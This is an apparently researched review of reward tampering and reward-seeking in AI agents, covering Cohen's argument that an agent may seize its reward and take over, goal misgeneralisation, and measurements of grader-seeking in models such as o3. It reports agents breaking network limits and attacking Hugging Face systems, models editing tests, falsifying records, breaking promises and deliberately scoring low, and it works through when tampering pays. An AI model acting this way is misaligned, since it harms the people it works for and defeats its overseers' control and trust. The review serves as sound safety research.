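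In the number task, this reduced cheating of every kind to almost zero, including the kind the monitor could not detect. The model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers added the same neurons but ignored the monitor, about 22% of answers were still hacks, so deleting neurons was not enough by itself. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating less in this task, though it did as well as GRAFT in a variant where only half the questions allowed a hack. Hu and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's research blog in October 2026, caution that they have tested GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors.

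### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past their network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) explain why in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, drawing on OpenAI's report and an independent investigation. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit a secret text as proof. Many had already obtained the text in unauthorised ways, but they kept attacking other systems to find ways to defeat a check on how they had obtained it. They expected this check because of a published description of the test, but OpenAI's grader did not perform it.

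The scoring gave the agents little reason to stop. Most of the tasks they discussed with each other were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and only a correct text earned credit. The worst penalty they expected was disqualification, which would deny them credit that they had no honest way to earn. Agents that thought they had already been disqualified expected no further penalty.

In Gans and Holden's model, occasional random audits deter such behaviour only if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot find out in advance what the auditors will check, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. If an agent can easily erase the evidence, no penalty is large enough. In the OpenAI case, the evidence of the main violation did survive. Deterrence failed because the penalty was too small and the grader was fixed in advance, both of which OpenAI controlled.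 Giving agents some credit for stopping would also have helped.

This explains what the agents stood to gain, but not why they pursued it. Baum argues that training on rewards made them treat safety instructions as obstacles. The experiments on penalties fit this claim, but nobody has confirmed it by training the same model with and without such rewards.

Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems during four cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's incidents on weak operational security and on the models'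 motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

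## Would a very capable agent take control of its own reward?

An agent that can act on the sensor, file or person that supplies its reward may be able to raise that reward without doing its task. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable agent would do this even if its designers had chosen a perfect reward. Cohen and Hutter think people would not survive the result, so they proposed holding such agents back.

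### The box and the camera

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box is never wrong, so a badly chosen reward can't explain what follows. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.

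The agent's past rewards fit at least two hypotheses: the reward equals the number on the box (the box hypothesis), or it equals the number the camera sees (the camera hypothesis). So far the two numbers have always been the same, but the agent can make them differ by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If the box displays 0.8 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the box hypothesis is false. In another version, from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, people reward an agent by smiling at its camera, and the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens.

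No observation could refute the camera hypothesis in the same way, because the agent learns about its reward only through the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the more general point that the agent can never separate the message from what it is about.

Designers could try to tell the agent that the paper doesn't count. Cohen discusses this in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose the operators press a button whenever the agent should ignore a reward. The camera hypothesis then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button", which is slightly more complicated but still fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen thinks enough changes of this kind might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and he would like researchers to find out whether they would.

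### When is the test worth making?

Whether the agent should test the camera hypothesis depends mainly on how far ahead it plans. Suppose that the box normally displays 0.8, that a test costs the agent one step's reward, and that the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.5. If the hypothesis is right, the agent can cover the lens and receive 1.0 at every later step, a gain of 0.2 each time. If it is wrong, the agent goes back to what it was doing. Over n steps, the expected gain is

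0.5 × 0.2 × (n − 1)

Over 1,000 steps, the gain from the test is about 100, compared with a loss of 0.8, so the agent should run the test. Over five steps, the gain is only 0.4, so the agent should leave the camera alone. With these numbers, the gain first exceeds the loss at ten steps.

The test can be worth making even if the camera hypothesis is unlikely. An agent that plans over n steps should make the test if the hypothesis has a probability above 4/(n − 1), which is about 0.4% for 1,000 steps and about four in a million for a million steps.

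This calculation leaves out the people watching, who might respond to the test by switching the agent off for good. Over 1,000 steps, the test then raises the agent's expected reward only if the chance of shutdown is below about 11%. Close supervision could therefore deter an obvious test, but it would also give the agent a reason to find a test that looks like ordinary work.

### The six assumptions

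The full argument depends on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. People can think of the camera hypothesis, so the agent can too.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which means that it gathers information when the information is worth the cost.
3. The agent has no strong built-in preference for the box hypothesis, so it doesn't dismiss the alternative without a test.
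4. The agent can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some plan would probably let it take over the world and secure its reward permanently.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win. People would try to stop the agent, and this assumption implies that they would fail.

The assumptions about hypotheses, planning, bias and cost imply only that the agent will cover its lens, which makes it useless. It becomes dangerous if the assumptions about taking over and winning also hold.

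### From a covered lens to a contest for energy

An agent that has covered its lens with paper may still be dangerous, because it has a reason to stop anyone from taking the paper away or switching the agent off. Unlike an addict whose mind is dulled by a drug, the agent can still plan to protect its supply of reward, as the University of Oxford points out.

The podcast's hosts asked why the agent wouldn't change its own code, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that the agent might set the memory cell that holds its reward to the maximum. But people could notice and shut it down the next day, so it would also have to secure the computer.

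The agent has no natural point at which to stop adding protection. Suppose it expects a million more steps with a reward of 1 each and sees a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all. Reducing that chance to one in ten million adds 0.9 to its expected total. Using energy to do this doesn't lower its reward, so the agent should keep building defences as long as they help at all, even against something as unlikely as a comet. People also need energy, for example to grow food, and Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Conversation that people would be competing with the agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth".

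An agent that was certain of the box hypothesis might also seek power, to keep the number on the box high. But the box measures how good the world is, so the agent could not raise the number by ruining the world. The general tendency to keep options open that Turner and colleagues' theorem describes is therefore not enough for this argument. The agent must also care about the signal instead of what the signal stands for.

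Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would cause a smaller version of the same disaster. People would switch off an agent that did anything obviously bad, so tampering would be a poor way to earn reward in the long run. If he is right, good behaviour from agents that couldn't stop people from switching them off is little evidence of how a stronger agent would behave.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

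Many agents earn high rewards without any theory of where reward comes from, and some researchers doubt that trained agents aim at reward at all. Cohen accepts that an agent can do a narrow task well without such a theory. In his example of a harder task, an agent gets 50 tries at one unfamiliar video game, then moves on to another. To do very well, it has to use its early tries to work out what earns points. He expects that some difficult and valuable work in the real world will also require agents to learn their goals as they go. This argument is more convincing for agents that still receive rewards while they work than for a policy that engineers train, freeze and then put to use.

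Rational planning isn't inevitable either. Cohen himself has designed a pessimistic agent that would not run the test, because it expects unfamiliar actions to go badly. He claims only that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will probably produce rational planners unless somebody deliberately builds something else.

Cohen makes a larger concession about bias. An agent that has known only chess can explain all its rewards with the very simple hypothesis that it gets a reward for winning. The equivalent of the camera hypothesis would have to describe the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and how that computer decides who has won. He thinks this hypothesis is so much more complicated that a rational agent would never spend any time on it.

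In AIXI's weighting, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. If the complicated hypothesis takes 100 more bits to describe than the simple one, and the rewards are the same as before, a test would be worthwhile only for an agent that planned over about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. A household robot or an office assistant needs a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway, so the difference might be only 10 bits, and a test would be worthwhile over about 4,100 steps. Nobody has measured these differences in a real agent. But the concession probably covers most of the successes in games, and perhaps AlphaTensor's search for algorithms, because those agents dealt only with a small artificial world.

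The chess agent would also struggle to make a test, because it can only move pieces. An agent that acts in the real world has many more options, and Cohen expects a very capable one to find a test that sacrifices little reward. A short enough planning horizon undermines this assumption, as the five-step example shows.

An agent also needs suitable actions to take over the world. A plasma controller that sets coil voltages probably couldn't do it, however clever it is. Cohen thinks that even an agent of unlimited ability might be unable to take over if it could only display text to an operator in a sealed room and cared only about rewards received before the operator left. When the hosts pointed out that large groups of people have tried to conquer the world and failed, Cohen agreed that it is hard. He assumes that a way probably exists for an agent with a wide enough range of actions, but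 he doesn't describe one.

KataGo's defeats by a human expert are a partial counterexample to the assumption about winning, which seems clear to Cohen. A very capable agent might have similar blind spots. But KataGo's attackers could practise against a fixed copy of it, and people might not get that chance against an agent that was already taking control.

People could also have other AI agents defending them. Cohen replies that if those agents want to control their own rewards, the stronger agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. But the offer works only on agents that meet the same assumptions about hypotheses, planning, bias and cost, so it would not tempt a defender that had no interest in controlling its reward. Designers could instead reward one agent for thwarting another of equal ability. Cohen compares this to two people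 throwing basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides and hoping that the balls collide every time.

### Wireheading and the delusion box

Researchers had worried about this kind of behaviour long before Cohen's paper. They call it wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through an electrode. According to *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the rats neglected food to do so.

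*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an idealised agent, modelled on AIXI, that can rewrite its own inputs. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and its environment. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace whatever the agent would have observed.

An agent that maximises reward can program the box to output a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it gives to such a box existing, and r̄ its average reward without using one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even on the generous assumption that a world with no box would pay the maximum reward. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

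P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.8, this threshold is 83%, far above the 0.4% in the camera example. It is higher because Ring and Orseau's agent commits itself to the box, while the agent in the camera example gives up only one step's reward to find out.

They considered three other kinds of agent. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes would fake the observations that count as success. One that tries to predict its inputs would feed itself predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because it can't learn anything about the world from made-up inputs.

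In a second version, the environment can change the agent's program. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can get a reward of 1 at every step as long as its program stays intact, so it only has to protect the program. Cohen's agent guards its camera for the same reason. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "arguments" rather than proofs, and *Model-based Utility Functions* describes the ones about the delusion box as incomplete.

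### Changing the reward function or changing its input

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that people use to update that program. In input tampering, it changes the information that the program receives, for example by covering the lens of a camera that supplies it.

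They analyse both with causal diagrams, in which arrows lead from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to more reward only if a path of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its reward. Without such a path, making the agent more capable won't create a reason. A path doesn't guarantee a reason, so a diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't prove that one exists.

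In their main example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area on a grid. Its reward at each step is

R = a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area)

The designers want a, the reward per diamond, to be 1 and b, the reward per rock, to be −1, but the program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also switch a and b itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the area, it receives 3 per step, while the intended settings would give −1.

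The remedy is for the agent to judge all future situations by the reward function it has now. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. Let Sₜ be the state at a future time t, and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time. At the present time k, an ordinary agent plans to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which it can increase by changing the later settings. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which always uses the present settings. If those settings assign a diamond −1, the agent gains nothing by planning to change that value to 1, because it still counts a future full of diamonds as bad.

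Such an agent may still resist correction. If it foresees that its later actions will follow the new settings, it has a reason to avoid the user, who would change its settings to make it collect diamonds. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe another version, which plans as if its current settings would guide all its later actions. This agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles.

Both versions depend on conditions that may not hold. One is that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other agents could read the settings, the agent might change them to convince others that it will cooperate. An agent that cares only about its present goal may also make a later goal impossible to achieve, for instance by pushing the diamond into a corner from which it can't be retrieved.

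The remedy also doesn't solve the problem of the box and the camera. In that example, the present reward function takes a picture and returns the number in it. It returns 1 for a picture of the paper, so it gives a high rating to a future in which the paper covers the lens.

For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on its camera image. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can still know there is no diamond in the goal area. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations reveal whether it has done the task. If people teach the agent this reward function by sending it rewards, it again has to work out whether those rewards depend on the state of the world or on the message that delivers them.

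Designers can also isolate or encrypt whatever computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They wanted other researchers to turn their designs into practical algorithms and test them in environments where tampering is possible.

### Which parts have researchers tested?

Only some steps of Cohen's argument follow by logic or arithmetic, and the experiments described below test only one of them.

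| Step | Basis | Tested in these experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Past rewards fit both hypotheses | Follows from the set-up | No test needed |
| A capable agent takes the camera hypothesis seriously | Assumed | No |
| The agent tests the hypothesis if a test is cheap and its horizon is long | Follows if the agent plans rationally | No |
| An agent that can set its own reward neglects its task | Proved for cases where tampering always pays more | Yes, in small agents |
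| The agent takes over the world to protect its reward | Assumes that a way exists and that the agent would win | No |

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves the step about neglecting the task, but only under strict conditions. Tampering must always be available and always earn the maximum reward of 1, while working on the task never earns more than some r below 1. The agent therefore gives up at least 1 − r in reward at each time step it spends on the task. The proof is simple because these conditions exclude anything that might make tampering difficult or risky.

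They then trained two language models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, to do three tasks and grade their own answers. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. When the larger model wrote summaries in this condition, its reward rose to about 0.95, but it scored only about 0.05 on an outside measure of quality. A model rewarded with the outside score reached about 0.20 on that measure. Models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 when their grades counted towards the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The smaller model also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model that tampers with its reward may still do the task.

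Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a case in which an agent that abandoned its task earned less reward than it could have earned by completing it. Agents trained with PPO had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also earned rewards for relieving three simulated needs, which grew over time, and had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. The rewards for relief cancel out over an episode in much the same way as potential-based bonuses, so an agent that never reaches the goal can't earn more than 0.75. In each of 200 sample layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal.

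With the reset available, the agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Their policies with the reset stayed close to random, so they had failed to learn a better available policy rather than found a clever way to get more reward. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, they learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they did not. The chance to tamper can therefore keep an agent from learning its task even if the agent does none of the rational planning in Cohen's argument. A better planner would have done the task here, so this failure is not evidence that tampering gets worse as agents become more capable.

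The researchers supplied the means of tampering in both experiments. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, also has one built in, a grid square that lets an agent replace all its rewards with a number of about 10¹⁶. These set-ups can show whether an agent uses a means of tampering it is given, but not whether it would look for one.

Other evidence comes closer to that question. Metoyer cites a finding by Denison and colleagues that language models trained on tasks they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems also looked for ways to defeat a check on their results. But they were trying to get credit for particular tasks, and the incident doesn't show that they wanted lasting control of their reward or could have kept it if people tried to stop them.

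## Do trained agents pursue reward itself?

Cohen's argument applies only to an agent that plans to get more reward, but a network trained on a reward may have learned to pursue something else or nothing in particular. Experiments have found both agents that ignore their reward and pursue something that used to accompany it, and language models whose honesty depends on what they believe a grader will reward.

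### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, who proved the theorem on power-seeking, argued in 2022 that trained agents do not, in general, try to get reward. His argument concerned policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the training program uses the reward to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action.

Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens the computations that find rubbish and pick it up. It doesn't strengthen computations for getting the button pressed, because the network hasn't been doing any. The robot may later learn what the button does, but Turner sees no reason for it to take over the button to collect reward, because by then it acts to keep rooms tidy, and pressing the button would gradually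 train it to do that instead of picking up rubbish. He thinks people mostly refuse to trigger their own pleasure directly for the same reason.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training maze, an agent that heads for red objects does as well as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy does not show that real agents will want reward, because it requires exploration so thorough that a real robot attempting it would soon destroy itself.

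Turner accepts that AIXI would pursue its reward. For other agents, he suspects that much depends on how far they search for good outcomes while acting. A decision-time planner differs from a PPO policy in this same respect.

### Cohen's reply and the answers to it

Cohen replied that an agent must pursue reward to do well at some tasks, such as his series of unfamiliar video games. His opponents answered that the agent could instead start with a rough idea of success and refine it for each game, as people do. Cohen thinks this answer concedes his point, because if the agent can recognise success only by the reward, then "find out what causes success and do it" and "find out what causes reward and do it" lead to the same actions. He also expects that an agent that has learned to pursue reward in new games will at least consider doing so in familiar tasks, and will find that it works there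 too.

People look like a counterexample, since reward shapes human learning and most people don't spend their lives stimulating their own reward circuits. Cohen answers that people don't learn their goals from reward alone. Sexual attraction, for instance, appears before any experience could have taught it. Inborn desires like this give people reasons to turn down a drug, and an agent trained purely on reward would lack those reasons. One critic objected that Cohen had misread the other side, whose account of the brain also includes inborn reward circuits and learning by prediction.

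The same critic pointed out that an agent can chase a score without valuing it for its own sake. A monk may know that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because the drug would change what he wants. Cohen responds that the deeper motive doesn't matter, because if an agent is trying to maximise its reward, one can work out what it will do without knowing why.

That is true as long as the agent keeps trying, but its motive also determines when it stops. Someone who plays for points because they enjoy competing has little reason to break into the scoreboard, and may lose interest in points when the game is over. Cohen's argument therefore depends on the strategy spreading from unfamiliar games to everything else the agent does, including tampering. Whether it spreads depends on how trained networks generalise, which we can't settle by argument alone.

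### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places after training, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

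The boat that circled in the lagoon scored highly on the wrong reward. Here the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin and rewarded exactly that, yet the agent scored badly on that reward once the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

*CoinRun* (2023) indicates how little the coin mattered. An agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

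"Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards throughout training, much as the box and the camera had always shown the same number in Cohen's thought experiment. Cohen's agent would run a test to find out which was correct, but this agent did not. It had learned in training to go right, probably because that is easier to learn.

Even the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, had wrongly learned to give its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not the coin was visible. The policy had learned something different from the critic. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot that the critic rated highest.

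Agents in other games pursued different substitutes for the reward. One agent was trained with a reward for reaching a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In later mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

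The agent became much more likely to go after the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them throughout the level. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, however, agents kept relying on its usual location until the training positions covered quite a large area.

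These results support Turner's claim that training on a reward need not produce an agent that pursues it. But the agents were small networks that saw only the screen, and they had no evident way to form a concept of reward. Varied training also would not distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that pursues the reward, because a correct reward function gives both the same reward. Their behaviour would differ only when the reward is wrong or absent.

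### Language models that know about graders

Turner's original argument assumed that an agent has no thoughts about reward when training begins. By 2025 he had accepted that this is false for language models. They learn about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so they can reason from the outset about how to satisfy a grader's criteria, and training can strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to higher reward. He now considers reward-pursuing models more likely than he did in 2022.

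He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them by itself, but his standard for what counts is demanding. The model would have to prefer getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward, reliably and in many settings, and it would have to try to influence the reward signal. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test doesn't qualify, because it may care about passing the test and not at all about the reward that follows.

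An early experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this. They trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with easy ones where it could flatter a user's opinions. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. Nobody had trained the model to edit this code, but it sometimes did, in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner reads the low rate as support for his view, because the model could have raised its reward and rarely did. The result also shows that a model trained on small dishonesties can go on to tamper with its reward without further training, though this model is now long out of date.

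More recent models often reason about their graders without being prompted. OpenAI trained its o3 model with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In March 2026, it reported that during the part of this training aimed only at capability, o3 reasoned more and more about how its work would be scored or monitored. On tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended, the share of answers in which o3 said it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no tasks of that kind.

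In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, this sort of reasoning became steadily more common while the answers stayed about the same length, so the increase was not simply due to the model writing more. The model also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking it. Reasoning about the evaluation also increased over training when a high score on a quiz would have blocked the model's release, but not when a low score would have blocked it.

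In some of the clearest examples, the model gives the answer a grader would reward instead of the one the user requested. In one, from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model identified the conflict and answered 4.

Written reasoning, however, is a poor measure of what drives a model. A model can mention its grader and then ignore it, or act on what it expects the grader to reward without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model had not written about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, which changed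 the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A model that pursues its grader's approval and one that pursues what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, an agent that earns high reward out of habit, like the boat, is not reward-seeking.

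Telling the model in its instructions what the grader prefers doesn't work well. Some models treated the statement as a trap, and one reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would really reward that. The researchers instead used training to instil the belief. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if the belief were true, and trained the model to predict their text. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, not how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

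A single new belief gives an ambiguous result. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and starts to use them. It may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw this happen in early trials. So they trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader G prefers a feature f while another party D, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers that have the feature, then

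gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the developer and about zero for one that ignored both.

Percentage points can mislead near the extremes, because a feature that already appears in 98% of answers has almost no room to rise. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore used the difference in log-odds:

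Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

where R₁ and R₂ are the two shares in the first formula. A rise from 50% to 60% and one from 98% to about 98.7% both multiply the odds by 1.5, so they count equally.

The researchers checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party every time on short Python tasks. It also mostly succeeded on three other sets of tasks, but the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers suspect that this model had not fully learned to please users. Repeating one training run five times with slightly different documents gave rates between 82% and 86%, so chance differences between runs are probably small compared with the larger gaps.

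### The gap grows during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved from early to late in its capability training and before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three harmless aspects of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

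On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was set against. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to anyone's preferences. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and less certain on some others, including a set of more realistic programming exercises. The researchers found that the rise was not explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or by their remembering the documents more often because they reasoned for longer.

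Coding style is trivial, so another experiment used honesty instead. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then got a programming task that required a certain editing tool. To get the necessary access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
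|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often without any new documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. It was able to keep its promise, and broke it only 9% of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, even though the same documents told it that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

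Such a model could pass an honesty test because it guessed that the testers were grading honesty, so passing would reveal little about how it behaves when it expects no grade.

### Models trained to cheat

The researchers also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained by rewarding them for passing programming tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. On the choice between list comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to 86 points for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5.

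The documents did not mention editing tests, and list comprehensions have nothing to do with cheating. If the model had learned only to edit test files, there would be no reason for it to adopt the grader's preferred coding style. Learning to cheat seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more attentive to the grader in general. This is harder to reconcile with Turner's original account, in which reward strengthens computations about the task, but it fits his later point that language models already have ideas about reward when training starts.

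The evidence is limited because the trend over training comes from a single run of one model and most of the tasks were short. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a small gap in another model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might notice an implanted belief and hide its reaction.

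### For its own sake, or as a means?

The gap shows that a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, but it doesn't show why. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other aim, for example because a poor score could lead its developers to retrain it. Both kinds of model behave the same way while someone is grading them. Once grading stopped or could no longer affect them, the model with another aim would be free to pursue it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this division is too simple, because several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

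One test is to offer a model an easy but obviously improper reward, such as the even number. A model with a long-term aim to protect should refuse, because taking the reward exposes its bad behaviour. The o3 checkpoint took it, which suggests the simpler motive of pursuing reward itself. But a model with a long-term aim might also take the reward if it expected its developers to do nothing drastic about such a small offence. The checkpoint's written reasoning doesn't settle this, because the checkpoint tends to speculate at length about what a test is really for, and this speculation can support almost any reading.

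Under either motive, the models followed what they took to be the grader's wishes, whereas Cohen's agent would seize control of the grading system and defend it. The measurements make one step in his argument more plausible, because they show trained models siding with the source of their reward against their developers. These results don't show whether such models would try to secure that reward permanently, which wasn't tested.

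### Does it survive safety training?

The o3 checkpoints had not had the safety training that developers normally give a model before release. That training might give a reward-seeking model better aims, or the model might keep seeking reward and learn only that safety graders reward good behaviour. Its behaviour during the training would look the same in either case.

OpenAI compared the late o3 checkpoint with the version it released, which had been through safety training. The results depended heavily on the test.

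| Test | Reasoned about grading or oversight | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not stated |
| Deliberately scoring low to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The first row looks like a success, but OpenAI cautions that the model may still take oversight into account while no longer writing about it. The last row shows both getting worse. Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

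These figures count what models wrote and did, but they don't measure how much the models' behaviour depended on the grader. The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b is more direct evidence, because that was a finished model OpenAI had released to the public. It suggests that some reward-seeking can remain after a developer's usual training. There is no measurement from before the safety training, so the gap can't show whether that training reduced the tendency or left it unchanged. Measuring the gap in the same model before and after would help answer this, provided the model still absorbs the implanted beliefs.

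## How can designers limit such an agent, and what does it cost?

A designer who can't be sure what a trained agent will pursue can still limit which actions it can take, how far ahead it plans and how far it departs from ordinary behaviour. The designer can also make the agent cautious about anything unfamiliar, or penalise it for side effects. Each limit reduces performance somewhat. Most also require something that may be hard to supply, such as a list of dangerous actions or a reliable example of safe behaviour.

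### Restricting actions and surroundings

The simplest limit is to withhold dangerous actions. The plasma controllers could only set coil voltages, and DeepMind's cooling system had to stay within limits that the data centre's operators set. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this a sensible precaution in *MONA* where people know which actions are risky. Even so, the limits on the cooling system reduced its energy savings.

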